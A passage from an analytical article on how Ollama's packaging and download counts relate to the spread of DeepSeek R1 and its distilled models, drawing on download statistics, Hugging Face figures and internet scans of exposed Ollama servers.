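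Ollama's names, `deepseek-r1:8b` and `deepseek-r1:70b`, were further from the rule because they did not contain "Llama" at all. It is less certain that the clause applied to Ollama, because it covers those who use Llama to make or improve a model. DeepSeek did the fine-tuning, and Ollama distributed compressed copies under shorter names. Ollama listed the original Llama licences at the bottom of its library page. NVIDIA went further for the 8B model, listing both the MIT licence and Meta's, with the words "Built with Llama".

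If DeepSeek had followed the clause, Ollama would have found it harder to present the Llama models as sizes of R1, because their official names would have started with another company's brand. But the clause could not have changed the default model's name, because the default was always a Qwen model and the Apache licence has no such rule.

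## How much did Ollama help R1 spread, and what do its download counts measure?

Ollama probably did a lot to spread the distilled models but very little to spread full R1. By May 2026 its library had recorded 85 million pulls, or downloads, of deepseek-r1. That total covers every size from 1.5B to 671B, and full R1 probably accounts for less than a tenth of it.

### What Ollama contributed

From launch day, anyone with Ollama could download and start a distilled model with one command. The download included sensible settings, so newcomers didn't have to look up DeepSeek's recommended setting for randomness.

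Ollama also let people try the models without sending anything to DeepSeek's servers. The US Navy, NASA, the state of Texas and Italy had banned the DeepSeek app over fears that it leaked data to the Chinese government, according to the security company UpGuard (2025). UpGuard thought these concerns should not, in theory, apply to a model running on a user's own computer, but warned that few users would inspect what they had downloaded. The privacy benefit came mostly with the distilled models, because few people could run full R1 at home.

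Businesses had similar reasons to run models locally. Cedric Clyburn of Red Hat wrote in *The state of open source AI models in 2025* that banks and telecommunications companies often have to keep data on their own premises. He listed DeepSeek R1 among the "smaller" models that such organisations use. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, so he may well have meant a distilled version.

Hugging Face also hosted the models, and other programs could run them. Ollama made them easier to run, but nobody has measured how many of its users would not have run them otherwise.

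### Tunguz's reading of the first week

Days after the release, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz used Ollama's download figures to gauge interest in R1, which he called a "massive open-weights model". He found that R1 had more daily downloads than any other model on Ollama, although its total downloads were still fairly low.

R1's download count was good evidence of interest, since people presumably typed "deepseek-r1" because they had heard of R1, but it was poor evidence that they were running a massive model. Tunguz did consider size, noting that Gemma and Phi were small and that Llama 3.3 came in much larger versions. But he did not mention that R1's default download had only 7B parameters, or that six of the seven sizes were distilled models.

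Tunguz's firm, Theory Ventures, led Ollama's $65 million funding round in July 2026, eighteen months after his R1 analysis. Nothing in that analysis or in his post about the investment suggests that he had a stake in Ollama in January 2025.

### How the total grew

Ollama shows a running total of downloads with no date, and the content of an archived page can be months older than the day someone saved it. Readers can estimate when a count was current because each page also shows how long ago Ollama last updated the entry. For example, a copy of Ollama's tag list for deepseek-r1 saved in March 2026 shows 69 million downloads and "Updated 4 months ago". Ollama last updated that entry in about July 2025, so the figure dates from about November 2025.

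The earliest total that can be dated this way is 61.7 million, from Ollama's list of models in early September 2025. The total was 69 million in November, 71.3 million a little later on Ollama's *deepseek-r1:8b* page, and 74.1 million in about December. The latest is 85 million, from Ollama's list in early May 2026. Only Meta's llama3.1 had more, with 114.1 million, and it had been available for about six months longer.

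Nearly three-quarters of the pulls came in the first seven and a half months, at about 8 million a month. The rate then fell to about 3 million a month. Tunguz had already written that downloads of every model are heaviest at the beginning and then decline.

### What a pull counts

Ollama's listing doesn't define a pull. If it means a download, someone who tries three sizes adds three to the total, and someone who follows Ollama's advice to fetch the May 2025 update adds another, while an office that shares one server might add only one. The total also combines different models under the same tag, since `deepseek-r1:8b` changed from a Llama model to a Qwen one.

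Some pulls probably involved no person at all. Between September 2025 and May 2026, the total for samantha-mistral, an old chatbot trained in philosophy and personal relationships, rose from 106,400 to 930,500. Two other obscure models, wizard-math and llama3-gradient, grew by almost exactly as much:

| Model | September 2025 | May 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| samantha-mistral | 106,400 | 930,500 | 824,100 |
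| wizard-math | 116,500 | 937,100 | 820,600 |
| llama3-gradient | 114,200 | 936,200 | 822,000 |

Software that worked through the whole catalogue is a more likely explanation for such similar increases than three unrelated groups of users, though Ollama has not confirmed this. An extra 820,000 pulls would be only about 1% of deepseek-r1's total, so this process can't explain why R1 ranked second. But popular models may attract other automated downloads, such as those from software tests that fetch a fresh copy each time.

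### An estimate for full R1

DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough way to estimate full R1's share. It is as large as full R1, and because Ollama lists no smaller versions of it, its count covers only the 671B model. In May 2026 it had 3.8 million pulls. If users pulled full R1 equally often, its share of the deepseek-r1 total was

$$\frac{3.8 \text{ million}}{85 \text{ million}} \approx 4.5\%.$$

The assumption of equal demand could be wrong in either direction. R1 was much more famous than V3, so more people may have wanted it. But the plain command `ollama run deepseek-v3` starts a 404 GB download, whereas users had to add the tag `671b` to get full R1. Some of V3's pulls may have come from people who didn't know how large it was and soon cancelled.

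Automated pulls also affect V3's count far more than R1's. V3's total rose by 1.6 million between September and May, and the process that seems to have inflated the obscure models' counts could account for up to half of that increase. The September figures, 2.2 million and 61.7 million, give a share of 3.6%.

Even 3.8 million is hard to believe as a count of completed downloads. That many copies of a 404 GB file would total about 1.5 billion gigabytes, and few people own a computer that could run the model. Ollama may be counting downloads that never finish. Probably far fewer people used Ollama to run full R1 than the estimate implies.

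### The comparison with Hugging Face

Hugging Face gives each model its own page and its own count, which avoids the pooling problem. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, list the ten most downloaded open models in each of seven size classes. Their figures for DeepSeek's models, as of 23 May 2026, include:

| Model | Downloads |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 24.7 million |
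| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.8 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 4.6 million |

Full R1 was the most downloaded model with more than 250 billion parameters, and it had about as many downloads as the 32B distilled model. The 7B and 8B distilled models missed the top ten in their size class, where the tenth-ranked model had 30.2 million downloads. The 1.5B model was also popular early on. *Explicit vs. Implicit Biographies* (2025), which used it to classify text, reported 1.8 million downloads in a month as of April 2025, apparently for that model.

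On Hugging Face, the two versions of full R1 together had 33.6 million downloads, about twice as many as V3. If the same ratio held on Ollama, full R1 would account for about 9% of the deepseek-r1 total instead of 4.5%. But the ratio may differ on Ollama, because Hugging Face also serves companies and researchers with data-centre hardware, who had more use for the full model.

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including requests from software, so its counts don't measure the number of people either. The 24.8 million downloads of R1 can't all be complete copies, since the model is larger than 650 GB. Lambert and Brand warn that bots and automated tests inflate the counts, especially for small models, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers may count only once. They still consider the counts useful because other measures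 of usage show similar trends.

One of those measures comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by other companies. According to Lambert and Brand, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 produced up to 75.6% of the tokens from leading open models on OpenRouter in June 2025. Users could run the full models there without owning the hardware. Hosted services, including DeepSeek's own app, probably did much more than Ollama to spread the full R1 model.

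### What servers were running

Surveys of Ollama servers show more directly which sizes people installed. Ollama has no built-in password, so if someone leaves a server open to the internet, anyone can list its models. Several research groups have scanned the internet for such servers.

UpGuard found about 7,000 exposed Ollama APIs, 434 of which had deepseek-r1. The sizes from 1.5b to 70b were fairly evenly represented, with the 70b version on 75 servers, but "only a few" servers, or around 1% of the 434, had the 671b version. UpGuard's page is dated July 2025 but describes R1 as released "last week", so the survey must date from about the end of January. Hackread's *7,000 Exposed Ollama APIs Leave DeepSeek AI Models Wide Open to Attack* adds that 14b and 7b were the most common sizes.

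Later surveys found the smallest model more often. Malware Patrol's *Over 14000 Ollama Instances Exposed to the Internet*, probably from mid-2025, found `deepseek-r1:1.5b` on 38.1% of a sample of 4,400 servers. The 7b, 14b, 32b and 70b versions together accounted for another 33%, and the 671b version was not among the most common models.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out the longest survey, *Ollama in the Wild*, scanning the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 and finding 152,137 server addresses. They counted each model once for each day it appeared on a server. The 1.5b version of R1 was the second most common model, with 3.93% of these observations, which means it was on about 15% of the servers on an average day. The default version, `deepseek-r1:latest`, had 2.61%.

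Xu and colleagues give no separate figure for full R1, but it made up at most 1.70% of their observations. That was the share of the whole "deepseek2" family, the architecture label Ollama gives to the 671B model, V3 and some older DeepSeek models. The distilled models count as Qwen or Llama. Even if every deepseek2 observation had been full R1, the 1.5b and default versions would have outnumbered it by almost four to one.

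Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) examined 10,600 servers that September, after removing thousands that looked like decoys set up by security researchers. When Censys asked the models to repeat their instructions, the largest group of similar answers, 9.06% of the total, began "Hi! I'm DeepSeek-R1". Only 0.23% of the running models were larger than 200 GB, so most of these answers must have come from distilled models, which had learned to imitate text produced with R1. A user who doubted Ollama's label and asked the model what it was could therefore have received the same misleading name.

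These servers are not a fair sample of Ollama's users. Many are rented machines in data centres, and a laptop behind a home router normally wouldn't appear in a scan. Strangers can also install models on an open server, so the owner may not have chosen everything on it. But full R1 was rare in every survey, and it was probably even rarer on laptops, which have less memory than servers.

### Ollama's own growth

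Ollama (2026) reported that 8.9 million developers used its software each month by July 2026, twice as many as in January, and that it had almost one million new installations a week. It announced these figures along with its $65 million funding round, which brought its total funding to $88 million.

Neither installations nor pulls are a count of users. In his post about the investment, Tunguz wrote that the number of developers was growing by nearly one million a week. But a rise from about 4.5 million to 8.9 million in roughly six months is fewer than 200,000 a week, so he seems to have treated installations as new users. Some people also doubted the 8.9 million. In *All Aboard Open Models*, the Hacker News discussion started by inferhaven, a commenter cited an estimate of 47.2 million software developers worldwide in 2025 and thought it very unlikely that even one in ten used Ollama. That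 objection is weaker if Ollama also counts hobbyists as developers.

None of the funding coverage credits R1 with this growth. Ollama's announcement does not mention DeepSeek, and both Tunguz's post and SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform* (2026) name it only in lists of model developers. According to The Next Web, Ollama's chief executive, Jeff Morgan, told reporters that the turning point came around January 2026, when open models became good enough for agentic work such as coding. That was a year after R1's release. R1 may still have brought Ollama many new users in early 2025, but the published user figures don't go back far enough to show it.
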